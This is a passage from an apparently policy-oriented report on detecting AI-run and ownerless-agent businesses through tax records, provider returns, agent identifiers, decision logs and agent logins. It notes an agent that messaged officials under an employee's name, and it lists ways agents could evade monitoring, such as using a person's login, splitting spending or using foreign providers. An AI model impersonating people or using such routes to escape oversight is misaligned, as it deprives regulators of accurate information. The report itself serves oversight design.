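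The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no ownerless agents exist, because a successful one would be hard to recognise. Its wallet might receive money from many customers, pay for computing every few days and never send anything to an exchange or a person. Investigators could search public blockchain records for that pattern, but they would also find it in the wallet of an owner who was saving the profits. They might be able to tell the two apart only once the savings were large enough for an owner to want to spend them.

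## Combining the records into a warning and testing it

An ownerless agent that files nothing leaves few records to combine, so a warning system has to start with businesses that do file. An analyst would link each business's records by its taxpayer number, compute the signals and combine them into a score. Officials would then survey a random sample of owners about who makes the decisions, and the analyst would use the answers to estimate how many businesses are run by AI agents. Several tax authorities have taken similar steps to look for fraud.

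### From separate records to one score

Even linking the records can be difficult, because tax, customs, social security and business registers in developing countries often have no common identifier, according to Mittra, Siwale and colleagues in *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*. Linked records may also disagree. Mittra and colleagues cite research on Uganda's VAT returns in which buyers and sellers reported different amounts in 79% of the monthly records for pairs of trading firms. An analyst couldn't trust the value added calculated for any single firm from data like that.

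Suppose the linking works and the analyst has three signals: no payroll in an industry where most firms have staff, an unusually large computing bill, and more sales than the owners could have handled alone. The analyst can combine them by estimating how much more common each signal is among AI-run businesses than among others. If 500 businesses in a million are AI-run, the starting odds that any one business is AI-run are 1 to 1,999. Say that having no payroll is 10 times as common among AI-run businesses, a large computing bill 20 times and implausibly high sales 5 times. For a business with all three signals, multiplying these figures raises the odds 1,000-fold to about 1 to 2, which is a probability of one in three.

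Multiplying like this works only if the signals occur independently within each group, and they probably don't. A programmer who works alone has no payroll and may also have a large computing bill. Among firms without payrolls, a large bill might be only 4 times as common in AI-run businesses as in others. The odds would then rise 200-fold instead, and the probability would drop to 9%. All these multiples are invented, and measuring the real ones would require a good sample of confirmed AI-run businesses.

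### One million businesses, 500 of them AI-run

Suppose a test catches 80% of the 500 AI-run businesses and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500. It flags 400 businesses correctly and about 9,995 wrongly, so its precision, the share of flagged businesses that are AI-run, is just under 4%. An official who phoned every flagged business would reach about 25 human-run businesses for each AI-run one. Precision is this low because the 1% error rate is 20 times the base rate of 0.05%.

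A second check could raise precision to about 44% if it kept all 400 correct flags and cut the wrong ones to about 500, or 0.05% of human-run businesses. If it also discarded a quarter of the correct flags by mistake, precision would be about 38%. In both cases, it would have to clear 19 of every 20 human-run businesses that the first test flagged, and these are the ones that look most like AI-run businesses. It would therefore need new evidence, such as itemised invoices or a phone call.

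If AI-run businesses became more common, precision would improve even without a second check. With 10,000 of them among the million, the original test would correctly flag 8,000 and wrongly flag 9,900, a precision of about 45%. A list of names is therefore least reliable early on, when a warning would be most useful.

### What the Delhi work found

Officials in Delhi had a similar problem with bogus firms, which exist only on paper and sell false invoices so that real firms can claim VAT credits. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) cites media reports that put the loss at around $300 million a year. Inspectors recorded the firms whose registrations they cancelled, but not the firms they visited and found to be genuine. The researchers therefore had some confirmed bogus firms and a huge group of firms whose status was unknown,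 including both honest firms and bogus ones that nobody had caught.

Mahajan and colleagues trained a model to distinguish the caught firms from all the others, then looked for uncaught firms with high scores. Bogus firms and their trading partners tended to have low profit margins. To test the model, the researchers hid all the data after a chosen date and checked how many of its suspects officials later caught. *Who's bogus?* (2018) used this test to estimate that acting on the model's recommendations would have recovered $40 million. The researchers also expected at least 75% of the 400 most suspicious firms to be bogus, but this was a forecast, not an inspection result.

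*Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports a field test of a model of this kind in an Indian state. Inspectors visited firms that the model flagged as suspicious, while the researchers withheld a randomly chosen group from inspection for comparison. The model identified non-existent firms accurately, but the inspections did not significantly increase cancelled registrations or recovered tax. The researchers blame selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's existing procedures.

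Missing labels distort a model's estimate of the total more than its ranking of firms. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a study of fraud in part of the Greek energy market. Suppose two firms' true chances of fraud are 60% and 30%, and officials miss a third of all fraud. A model that treats every uncaught firm as honest would learn chances of 40% and 20%. It would still rank the first firm above the second, but its scores would understate total fraud by a third.

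The share that officials miss is hard to estimate from the same data. In a simulated example with 100 firms and a true miss rate of one third, Bourazas and colleagues put it at 23%, with a likely range of 6% to 36%. Their ranking of firms looks more promising. Greek officials had already reinspected two of the top six and found both non-compliant, and they chose the other four for follow-up.

The ranking is reliable only if officials miss the same share of cases among all kinds of firm. That is unlikely for AI-run businesses, because the known ones mostly have owners who wanted publicity. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, where they trained a model on Italian audits that officials had chosen rather than on random ones. In Delhi, there were also hundreds of caught firms to learn from, and an inspector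 could check whether a firm existed by visiting its address, whereas a visit to a business with no staff may not show whether a person or an AI sets its prices.

### Estimating the total from a sample

Even if the test is poor, officials can estimate how many flagged businesses are AI-run by questioning a random sample. In the example, the analyst could draw 1,000 of the 10,395 flagged businesses at random, and officials could ask each one who chooses its products, prices and suppliers. About 38 should turn out to be AI-run, which implies about 400 among all the flagged businesses, plus or minus roughly 120. To identify all of them, officials would have to question all 10,395 businesses.

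The 100 AI-run businesses that the test missed are harder to count because they are scattered among 989,605 unflagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged businesses would most likely contain none, but that result would be consistent with agents running as many as 0.3% of the unflagged businesses, or about 3,000. The analyst could conclude only that agents run between about 300 and 3,500 businesses in total. That range is too wide to be a good estimate of the true number, 500, but it does show that agents don't yet run 1% of businesses, which would be 10,000. For an early warning, that is more useful than a list of flagged businesses, 96% of which are not run by agents.

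Mahajan and colleagues also planned to spread inspections across firms with different scores, because nobody knew what share of Delhi's firms were bogus.

Inquiries work only if businesses answer them, and most of the Ecuadorian firms that Carrillo and colleagues studied did not respond to the notices they received. If 60% of human-run businesses replied but only 30% of AI-run ones did, the estimate for the flagged group would fall from 400 to about 200. The bias could also go the other way, since an agent that handles the mail may answer every letter. Officials would need to visit or phone some of the businesses that didn't reply.

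The analyst could also run the whole system on records from 2019, when no AI agent could run a business. Every flag would be wrong, so the share of businesses flagged would be the false-flag rate. That rate may have changed since then for reasons unrelated to AI agents, such as the pandemic or new tax rules. Even a rise from 1% to 1.04% would add 400 wrong flags, as many as there are correct ones.

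Some alarms would be due to chance. If the analyst checks 80 sectors every quarter, and each has a 5% chance of crossing the alarm level when nothing has changed, an average of four sectors will set off false alarms each quarter. Requiring a sector to cross the level two quarters in a row would cut this to about one false alarm every five quarters, but would delay warnings by three months. That lower rate holds only if the errors are independent, and a tax change could easily affect many sectors for two quarters running.

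### Other measures of the AI economy

Economists are also trying to measure AI without tax records. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate an "AI GDP" for the United States. They start with the electricity that AI data centres use, convert it into hours of work by each type of chip, and multiply those hours by the chip's rental price. By this method, spending on AI computing was $219 billion in 2025.

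Korinek and McKelvey then imagine the AI sector as an island that imports electricity and labour and sells AI services to everyone else. They assume that half the computing goes into developing models, which they count as investment, and that companies use the other half to provide services, which they sell at a 50% mark-up. Subtracting the cost of electricity and labour leaves an AI GDP of about $251 billion in 2025.

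AI GDP grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025 in current dollars, and by about 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. Most of the difference comes from the falling price of running a model of a given ability, which Korinek and McKelvey estimate at 94% a year after allowing for longer answers. They acknowledge that better scores on AI tests may not produce equal gains in economic value. A shop whose agent uses a much better model for the same money doesn't sell 16 times as many tables, so current-dollar growth is probably the better comparison with tax data.

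The one clear advantage of this method is that it includes agents whose owners file nothing, as long as the agents run in American data centres. But it counts a student's question to a chatbot the same way as an agent's order to a wholesaler.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, has no separate line for AI in the national accounts, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In June 2026 its director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year. They are meant to cover AI production, including data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use.

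SUERF's *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* explains how the BEA builds this kind of account. The BEA finds the relevant products in the tables that underlie GDP, isolates the relevant share of each where necessary, and calculates how much each industry contributes. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes a similar account that Britain's Office for National Statistics is preparing. If these accounts measure the production of AI, they will show how much AI companies sell but not whether AI runs their customers' businesses.

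Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index based on how much people use AI. AI providers, which already count the tokens their models process, would convert these counts into a common unit and report anonymous totals by industry and region. The US standards agency, NIST, could set the rules. Brookings suggests the index could give early warning of changes in demand for workers. In the longer term, Brookings wants the national accounts to record AI investment and services separately.

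Of these measures, the index would best complement tax records. If AI use in retail tripled while more retail sales came from firms without a payroll, the two sources would support each other. But a provider that sells to a platform such as Polsia may not know which industries the platform's users are in. The index would also miss models that companies run on their own servers.

Surveys of AI adoption count businesses that use AI, a much broader group than those run by it. Just over 21% of US businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. In the example, that would be 210,000 businesses, of which only 500 are AI-run. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

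| Measure | What it counts | Coverage | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records with random inquiries (proposed) | AI-run businesses | Registered businesses | Weeks to years, depending on the record |
| AI GDP | Value added by AI computing | US data centres | 2025 estimate in May 2026 |
| BEA statistics | AI production | United States | First release promised for 2026 |
| Brookings index (proposed) | Tokens by industry and region | Customers of participating providers | Close to real time |
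| Business surveys | Firms that use AI at all | A sample of US businesses | Every month or quarter |

### Which record would change first

The next table shows when an analyst could expect to see something that happened in January 2026. The dates follow from filing deadlines and from how long agencies took to publish their latest figures.

| Record | When January 2026 becomes visible | What might change |
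|---|---|---|
| E-invoices | January or February 2026 | Computing purchases |
| US business applications | Mid-February 2026 | New businesses with no plans to hire |
| British payroll reports | February 2026 | Number of staff |
| US quarterly payroll returns | End of April 2026 | Number of staff |
| British quarterly VAT returns | Around May 2026 | Value added |
| US GDP, second estimate | Late May 2026 | Spending on computers and software |
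| US Form 1099-K | Early 2027 | Online sales |
| US corporate income tax returns | As late as October 2027 | Purchases and profit |
| Country-by-country reports | End of 2027, or March 2028 for foreign authorities | Revenue per employee |
| US industry productivity accounts | Around April 2028 | Output compared with labour |
| US Nonemployer Statistics | Autumn 2028 | Businesses without employees |

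GDP is published quickly for a figure that covers a whole economy. The BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) was out by 27 November, when Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) analysed it. The second estimate raised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, so the first GDP figures on AI can soon change. The detailed industry accounts take much longer, and the edition that BEA (2026) released in April ended with 2024.

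Records do not necessarily arrive in the order in which a business changes. Suppose a shop tries out agents alongside its staff from January and dismisses the staff at the end of March. Its computing purchases would rise in January, and an authority with e-invoices could see this almost at once. By April or May, British payroll reports would show that the staff had left. The VAT return for April to June would arrive around August and show whether the shop's value added had fallen.

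Computing purchases would therefore probably change first, if the government collects detailed invoices and the shop doesn't buy its agents as part of a general software subscription. In the United States, the first sign would more likely be the payroll return due at the end of July. For a business that agents run from the start, the first record is its registration, but that application may look like any other business's.

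### Whether tax authorities have the staff

The International Growth Centre, a research organisation, surveyed 25 Commonwealth countries in July 2025 about how their tax authorities use AI. Mittra and colleagues report that 27% already had a specialist AI or big data team and another 33% planned one. With so few countries, one or two different answers would change these percentages by several points. 36% named connecting their data as their top priority when adopting digital tools. Nearly three quarters used both outside suppliers and their own staff, which would raise difficult questions about access if a supplier also sold AI agents.

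A small team may be enough to build the scores. Senegal's tax authority set up a data unit with researchers in 2015, and its six data scientists digitised records, cross-checked returns and improved the choice of firms to audit. The inquiries would probably need more people. If each inquiry took half a day, the 2,000 in the example would occupy about five officials for a year, and checking all 10,395 flagged businesses would occupy about 24. A country that already struggles to audit known fraud would have trouble justifying either number of staff, especially if the businesses owe no extra tax.

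### How firms would adapt

Businesses may change what they report once they know the signals. From August 2021, India's online tax system automatically stopped firms from issuing VAT credits to their customers if the firms had not filed payment returns for the previous two months. Gupta, Velayudhan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Revenue Collection Capacity through Automation*, studied the effect in Delhi. The firms they suspected of creating fake credits were about 0.3% of taxpayers but accounted for 60% of the excess credits.

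After the rule took effect, these firms became twice as likely to stop filing, and they didn't start paying. Their customers' net tax payments rose by 5% over the next eight months with no fall in sales, which suggests that many of the credits had been fake. The rule raised revenue, but it would have confused anyone using tax returns to count such firms, because a firm that stops filing may have closed or moved its business somewhere less visible.

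Other firms might keep filing but stay just under the limits. *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, by Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, shows that fake transactions in Ecuador clustered just below the thresholds used in the financial system. If officials flagged gift shops that spent ten times as much on computing as their competitors, an owner could spend nine times as much, or buy the same agents through an agency that bills for "marketing services". Firms can also adjust the figures that officials find hard to check. Carrillo and colleagues found that Ecuadorian firms offset newly declared revenue with extra costs.

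If half of the 400 AI-run businesses that the test flags did something like this, it would flag only 200. The analyst might then report that AI-run businesses were becoming less common when only their paperwork had changed. Repeating the random inquiries among unflagged businesses would help, but a sample of 1,000 would rarely include any of the 300 AI-run businesses that the test would then miss. Signals based on trading partners' records would probably remain more reliable.

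How far owners go to avoid detection would depend on how the authority uses the flags. Running a business with AI agents is generally legal, so most owners would have little to gain from disguising it if the authority published only sector totals, but much more if each flag could lead to an audit.

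## Writing reporting rules for AI-run businesses

Officials have to infer who runs a business from its payroll, invoices and sales because filings don't record who makes the decisions. A legislature could change that by requiring the business, its suppliers or the companies that handle its money to report what AI agents do.

Tax filing is a convenient way to collect reports on AI-run businesses. Faivre and Cen argue for taxing AI partly because governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and tax authorities hold records on many AI companies that they can check new filings against. Their argument also works for a rule that collects only information, because such a rule could use existing tax numbers, deadlines and penalties. They add that small firms would cope better with a tax than with most AI regulation, since they already file returns and can ask an accountant for help. This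 is less convincing when firms must report things they don't already record. A cloud company can take each customer's yearly spending from its billing system, but a shopkeeper has no record of whether a person or an AI made each decision.

The table compares six possible rules. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Rule | Who reports what | Threshold | Who can check it | Main cost | Easiest way around it |
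|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question on tax returns | The business states whether agents make most of its decisions | $100,000 of yearly sales | Officials, through random inquiries | Owners' time | Answer no |
| Named person | The business names a responsible adult and confirms the name yearly | None | The named person and the bank | A yearly identity check | Pay someone to lend their name |
| Agent identifier | Buyers and sellers mark invoices and payments that agents made | Same as for e-invoices | The trading partner and the card company | New invoice and payment software | Let the agent use a person's login |
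| Provider return | Cloud and AI companies report large customers' spending and tax numbers | $5,000 a year per customer | The customer's own invoices and returns | Collecting and checking tax numbers | Use a foreign provider or private servers |
| Decision log | The business records agents' decisions and shows them on request | $1 million of yearly sales | Suppliers and banks, from their own records | Inspectors' time | Delete or invent entries |
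| Agent login | The tax authority records when an agent uses its website | None | The authority, from login patterns | A new identity system | Give the agent the owner's password |

### A question on the tax return

The wording of a question matters at least as much as owners' honesty. In the earlier example of a million businesses, agents ran 500. Suppose 60% of those answer yes, and one in 1,000 human-run businesses also answers yes because the owner misreads the question. The authority would receive 300 correct yes answers and about 1,000 wrong ones. A vaguer question, such as "Do you use AI to make business decisions?", could produce far more wrong yes answers, since about a fifth of US businesses use AI for something.

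Asking a million owners would also be an expensive way to find 500 AI-run businesses. If each owner needed ten minutes to read the guidance and answer, together they would spend about 167,000 hours a year. At $40 an hour, that comes to $6.7 million, or more than $13,000 for each AI-run business. A sales threshold that exempted four fifths of businesses would cut the cost to $1.3 million but would also exempt many new AI-run businesses.

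In return, the authority would get the owner's own statement about who makes the decisions, which no other tax record offers. Some owners who would never volunteer that information would still hesitate to lie about it on a tax return. Their answers could help an analyst build the sample of confirmed cases that a detection model needs.

### What layoff notices have shown

New York asks employers a similar question about layoffs. Since March 2025, the state's form for reporting large layoffs has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

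Employers did name AI as a reason for job cuts in a national count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that they cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the first 11 months of 2025 and 142,393 in the same months of 2026. The New York notices cover one state and a somewhat different period, but their total of zero is still hard to believe. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, attributes the zero to a lack of clear guidance about what counts and whether employers have to answer.

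California has tried to be more specific. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) explains that Senate Bill 951 applies when AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes a displacement by replacing or automating jobs. Employers must add information about the displacement to the layoff notices that state law already requires. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. The state will also publish a quarterly summary.

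The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The extra burden on small firms looks light because, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the law doesn't change which employers have to give notice, and the existing rules apply only to sites with at least 75 workers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026) estimated, based on an earlier version of the bill, that the state would spend $1.8 million to set up the system and at least $400,000 a year to run it.

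Since October 2026, Connecticut law has required employers to state in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, according to Giella.

A US Senate bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would go further. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to report four numbers within 30 days of the end of each quarter: people they laid off, people they hired, vacancies they decided not to fill and people they are retraining. Each number would include only changes "substantially due to" AI. The Labor Department would publish the results by industry within 60 days of the end of the quarter, which is faster than almost any tax record. It would also decide which private companies have to report, and could base that decision on revenue as well as number of employees. Members of the House introduced their own version in June, according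 to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).

These laws and bills would help an analyst see where established employers are replacing staff, but they would reveal very little about businesses that agents have run from the start. A retailer that never had employees would report no layoffs, hires, unfilled vacancies or retraining, even if it sold $20 million of goods. A version of Senate Bill 951 that the California Assembly considered comes slightly closer, because it also required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. However, that requirement would still apply only to employers that used to hire.

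### A person responsible for each business

Under the second rule, every registered business would name a living adult who accepts responsibility for its filings. Many countries collect a name at registration, but it can go out of date or belong to someone who lent it for a fee. A yearly confirmation would keep the name current. To deal with lent names, the authority could compile a list of all the businesses that name each person and send that person the list. Anyone whose name a stranger had used would then find out, and the authority could ask a person named by 500 businesses to explain.

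The rule would need a penalty that affects a business with nobody in charge. If the last member of a limited liability company left and no one replaced them within 60 days, the tax authority could suspend the company's tax number. In a country with VAT, its business customers could then no longer reclaim the VAT on what they bought from it, giving them a reason to stop buying.

This rule would give officials someone to ask, though it wouldn't show whether an agent runs the business. It should apply regardless of sales, because a company that exists only on paper can grow quickly and costs very little to abandon.

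### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed identifiers and activity logs as ways to learn who uses agents, where, how and why. An identifier is a piece of data attached to what an agent produces. When an agent sends a request to a website, for example, the identifier could be a line in the request's header. It might show only that an agent sent the request, or point to a particular agent and to an "agent card" listing its user, developer, goals and permissions.

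A tax authority would need much less information than a full agent card contains. An e-invoice could have one field showing whether an agent placed the order and another showing whether an agent set the price. The supplier writes the invoice and knows whether its own agent set the price, but it would have to rely on the buyer's software to report whether an agent placed the order.

Since 2024, companies have built some of what Chan and colleagues described. Mercury's agent cards, for example, let the card company distinguish an agent's purchases from the staff's. The card company could pass that information on to the seller or the tax authority, but the tax filings described so far have no field for it.

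Identifiers would mark the transactions that agents carry out, but a business with marked transactions isn't necessarily run by agents. A dentist's agent might reorder gloves and paper towels while the dentist decides everything else. The share of a business's purchases that are marked would be more informative than the number. If agents placed 5% of the dentist's orders by value and 95% of a nearby gift shop's, it would make more sense to ask about the gift shop.

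An agent can avoid the marker by clicking through a website as a person would. Chan and colleagues discuss tests to detect disguised agents and identity checks for risky transactions, but acknowledge that agents might forge or steal documents. They expect convenience to help, because connections designed for software are often easier for agents to use than websites. A wholesaler could offer such a connection only to agents with identifiers.

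That could leave customers dependent on a few approved AI suppliers, which Chan and colleagues consider a serious risk. As one remedy, they suggest an organisation similar to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. They also suggest starting with voluntary standards and giving business uses priority over personal ones. They don't call for governments to adopt any of these measures immediately.

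### Returns from cloud and AI companies

In a provider return, each computing provider would report its customers' names, tax numbers and total spending for the quarter. The tax authority could then see which businesses buy a lot of computing. The return would be especially useful in the United States, where no VAT invoice records the purchase.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, is redesigning its information returns on bank interest and card sales in ways that would also suit a return on computing purchases. *Better use of new and improved third party data* proposes that companies report automatically instead of waiting for a notice, and that they report more often and in a standard format. Companies would also have to ask customers for a tax identifier and check the quality of the data. The identifier matters most, because without it an official has to guess which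 of several businesses named Smith Consulting spent $80,000 on computing.

The reporting threshold should be low. In the earlier invoice example, an AI-run consultancy spent €100,000 a year on computing and an AI-run gift shop spent €10,000. A $50,000 threshold would miss the shop, while a $5,000 one would include both. If AI prices then fell by 90%, the shop's bill would drop to about €1,000 and it would no longer appear in the returns, even though it operated exactly as before. The authority would therefore need to review the threshold at least once a year.

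A customer could also split its spending among three providers, paying each $4,500, and none of them would report it. Chan and colleagues mention a partial precedent in American derivatives markets, where the regulator collects identifying information on large traders so it can combine their accounts at different brokers. A tax authority could similarly combine a customer's returns from several providers, but only if the threshold for each provider is low enough to require a return.

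The gaps that are harder to close involve resellers, private servers and foreign providers. A reseller such as Polsia should have to report its own customers, because otherwise thousands of small businesses would appear as one large buyer. A business that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines has no provider to report it. Foreign providers might ignore the rule, although those that want American or European business customers would have some reason to comply.

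The return should leave out prompts and conversations. Chan and colleagues warn that because a few companies provide most of the world's cloud computing, monitoring those companies' users would come close to monitoring much of society. Spending totals reveal far less and are enough to compare one gift shop with another.

### Decision logs and the British inspection plan

Chan and colleagues suggest that both the company supplying an agent and the services the agent uses keep activity logs. That would partly solve the problem of owners being able to rewrite the agent's log. If the owner's log shows that a person ordered 500 candles on Tuesday afternoon, but the wholesaler's log shows an order from the agent's account at 3 a.m. on Monday, an inspector knows that one of them is wrong.

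The model's supplier may not be able to provide such a log. Chan and colleagues found that some suppliers offered business customers a service without logging, and that Google's version kept logs for only 72 hours. The rules should therefore require the business that uses the agent to keep a log.

Storing the log would cost very little. A company that changes 4,000 prices a day would create about 1.5 million entries a year, which at a kilobyte each would fit on a cheap memory stick. Reading them all would take a long time, but an inspector could check 200 at random to estimate roughly what share a person had approved.

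Britain is preparing to inspect some of these records, although for a different purpose. Section 114 of the Finance Act 2008 helps HMRC inspect computers that hold tax records. Draft clauses published in July 2026 would replace "any computer" with "anything", which the UK government (2026) says is meant to include software logic, code, metadata, transaction logs and cloud systems. Under the *Draft Finance Bill Measures*, anyone who "created, developed or produced" a system could also have to help HMRC inspect it.

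The change would apply only where another law already lets HMRC officials demand the records, and existing safeguards, including tribunal approval and appeal rights, would continue. The explanatory note doesn't mention AI. IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026) raises the possibility that HMRC could seek AI-generated tax calculations, but adds that the draft doesn't explicitly authorise access to whole chatbot conversations. According to Ingham's *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations* (2026), the consultation closed on 7 September, and the government expects the changes to take effect in 2027 if Parliament passes the Finance Bill.

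The plan would help an inspector who wanted to know how an agent calculated a shop's VAT or why it recorded a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist. It would probably not help an official who only wanted to know whether an agent set the shop's prices, because the tax due is the same either way. The draft clauses don't require any business to keep a log. A separate duty to keep one would have to specify the log's contents, and a reasonable minimum would be the time of each action, the agent that took it, what the agent did and whether a person approved it.

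### Separate logins for agents

The last rule concerns agents that deal with the tax authority. Australian officials have started to plan for them. At a conference in September 2026, Mark Sawade, the chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, predicted that people would eventually have a personal agent fill in their tax return and deal with the government's own agents. Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026) reports that Sawade considered this "a long way" off. Jonathon Thorpe of Services Australia, which runs Australia's welfare and health payments, said that the government lacked the "plumbing" to establish an agent's identity. Thorpe also asked who would be responsible if someone gave an agent too much freedom and it made a mistake.

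The Australian officials were discussing better public services, but if they build an identity system for agents, the tax office could also use it to record which returns agents file, at little extra cost. Britain's rules for human advisers are a possible model. Since April 2026, advisers who deal with HMRC on a client's behalf have had to register with it and meet minimum standards. An agent could similarly have its own login, linked to the taxpayer it works for and limited to certain tasks.

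Owners would need a reason to give their agents separate logins, since sharing their own password is easier. The tax authority could let agents with separate logins submit returns in bulk or get answers immediately. It could also look for returns completed under an owner's login faster than a person could complete them, such as 12 pages in four seconds.

An agent login is weak evidence about who runs the business. Filing a tax return is bookkeeping, and many owners would let an agent do it while still making every other decision themselves. The login would be more useful for showing officials whether they are dealing with an agent, which might have prevented Mona from messaging Swedish officials under an employee's name.

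### A sample rule

The following draft combines the question with a named person and a log. It uses the five kinds of decision that define an AI-run business.

> 1. A business must file an agent statement for any quarter in which it sold more than $25,000 and AI agents made most of its decisions in more than half of these areas: what to sell, what to charge, whom to buy from, whom to hire and how to advertise. The business leaves out any area in which it made no decisions.
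> 2. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions over many steps. Software that only applies a formula a person wrote is not an AI agent.
> 3. An agent makes a decision if no person considered that decision individually before it took effect. Decisions by a contractor's agents count.
> 4. A company that runs several separate businesses applies the test to each one.
> 5. The statement lists the areas, the AI suppliers and an adult who can stop the agents. The business keeps a supporting log for three years.

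The definitions respond to problems that Faivre and Cen describe. They warn that most definitions of AI are brittle, because firms can relabel a system, change it slightly or split into several companies to fall outside the rule. The clause on contractors is meant to stop an owner from avoiding the rule by hiring a "management agency" whose agents run the shop. Faivre and Cen also suggest relying on firms' own marketing, since a company that advertises an AI product would struggle to deny selling one. That might work for taxing AI suppliers, but it would be a poor test for identifying AI-run businesses, because it would include Swan AI, despite its three human founders, and miss an owner who doesn't mention the agent.

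#### An AI-run shop

The AI-run gift shop in the invoice example spends about €200,000 a year on stock and computing, so if it covers its costs, its sales are well above the threshold. It hires nobody, so only four of the areas apply. Agents make the decisions in all four, which means the owner has to file. If the owner doesn't, a provider return showing unusually high spending on AI by a shop without a payroll would give officials a reason to write to the owner.

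The owner could try to avoid the rule by approving every decision. Someone who approves 200 decisions in 40 seconds has clearly not considered each one, and the log would record the times. An owner who takes ten minutes over the same list spends three seconds on each decision, which is enough to notice an absurd price but not to assess a new supplier. Officials and courts would have to decide how much review is enough, and until they did, honest owners could reach different conclusions.

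The draft would also miss Andon Café, one of the best-known cases. The café had about $5,700 in sales in its first three and a half weeks. At that pace, its quarterly sales would have been about $21,000, below the threshold, and sales later fell. Lowering the threshold to $10,000 would have included its opening months, but many more small human-run businesses would then have to read the rule to find out whether it applied to them.

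#### A firm that uses AI for bookkeeping

Suppose a plumbing firm has five employees and sells $800,000 of work a year. An agent records its invoices, chases late payments and files its tax returns, while the owner chooses the jobs, prices and staff. Bookkeeping isn't one of the five areas, so the firm doesn't have to file a report. If the agent also started ordering pipes from the cheapest supplier, it would control one of the five areas, well short of half.

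The result would be less clear if the agent also quoted prices and placed advertisements. The firm would then have to file, even though the owner hires the plumbers and they do all the physical work. That result is defensible under the definition, but the owner would probably be surprised that the firm counts as AI-run. Guidance with examples like this one would help more than refining the legal text further.

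#### An ownerless agent

The sample rule would accomplish nothing if the agent selling $150,000 of research reports a year through an app had no owner. There would be no adult to name, and a duty to file requires someone the law can hold responsible for filing.

Officials would have to learn about the agent from others. The draft British clauses would help by letting HMRC demand information from crypto companies without prior approval from a tribunal or the taxpayer. HMRC could also ask a business for more kinds of identifying information, such as an email address or tax reference, when it has a clue to who a taxpayer is and the business can identify them. These powers could quickly expose an owner hiding behind an agent. If there was no owner, the crypto company might have only a wallet address and a list of payments.

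A stronger version of the provider return would prohibit cloud and AI companies from selling more than $5,000 of computing a year to any customer without a verified tax number. An ownerless agent that needed more would have to use someone else's identity, split its spending, move to a provider that ignores the rule or stop working. Some ownerless agents would evade the rule, but it would make it harder for them to grow large.

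### When only honest owners comply

Incomplete reporting can still produce a useful estimate of the number of AI-run businesses if officials know roughly what share of them file. This matters because critics could reasonably say that the sample rule would burden honest owners and tell officials little about dishonest ones. Suppose 300 businesses file agent statements, and officials separately make random inquiries and find 40 AI-run businesses, 24 of which had filed. That suggests that 60% of AI-run businesses file, so the total is about 500. With only 40 cases, the real total could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 670. It could be higher still if owners who don't file are also better at deceiving the officials who call them.

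This correction needs at least some honest filers. New York's checkbox produced none, and no calculation can turn zero reports into an estimate.

An authority could get more owners to file by rewarding those who do. Chan and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators consider compliance when deciding how far users are liable for what their agents do. For example, an owner who had filed a statement and kept a log could pay a lower penalty if the agent made an honest mistake on a tax return. Officials would get the log in return.

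The provider return should probably come first, since it doesn't depend on owners' honesty and most of the data already exist in billing systems. Even so, a new law could easily take two years. California's employers have nine months to prepare for a fairly modest change to an existing notice, and the federal jobs bill has been before Congress for more than a year. At the growth rate in the earlier example, the AI-run share of a sector would rise from 1% to 16% in two years. In the meantime, providers could voluntarily publish their business customers' total spending by industry and quarter, without naming anyone.

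## Deciding who may use the data and what a warning leads to

Governments can share anonymous totals fairly easily, but tax records about named businesses are much harder to share. An AI safety body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, has no general right to see these records, and an official who hands them over without legal authority may be committing a crime. Such a body would therefore learn from a warning system only what the tax authority could lawfully tell it.

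### What an AI safety body could receive

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, makes American tax records confidential unless the code allows a disclosure. It lists who may receive records and for what purpose, and AI safety bodies are not on the list. The section does not cover data that can't be used to identify a particular taxpayer, even indirectly, so the IRS could give a safety body anonymous totals.

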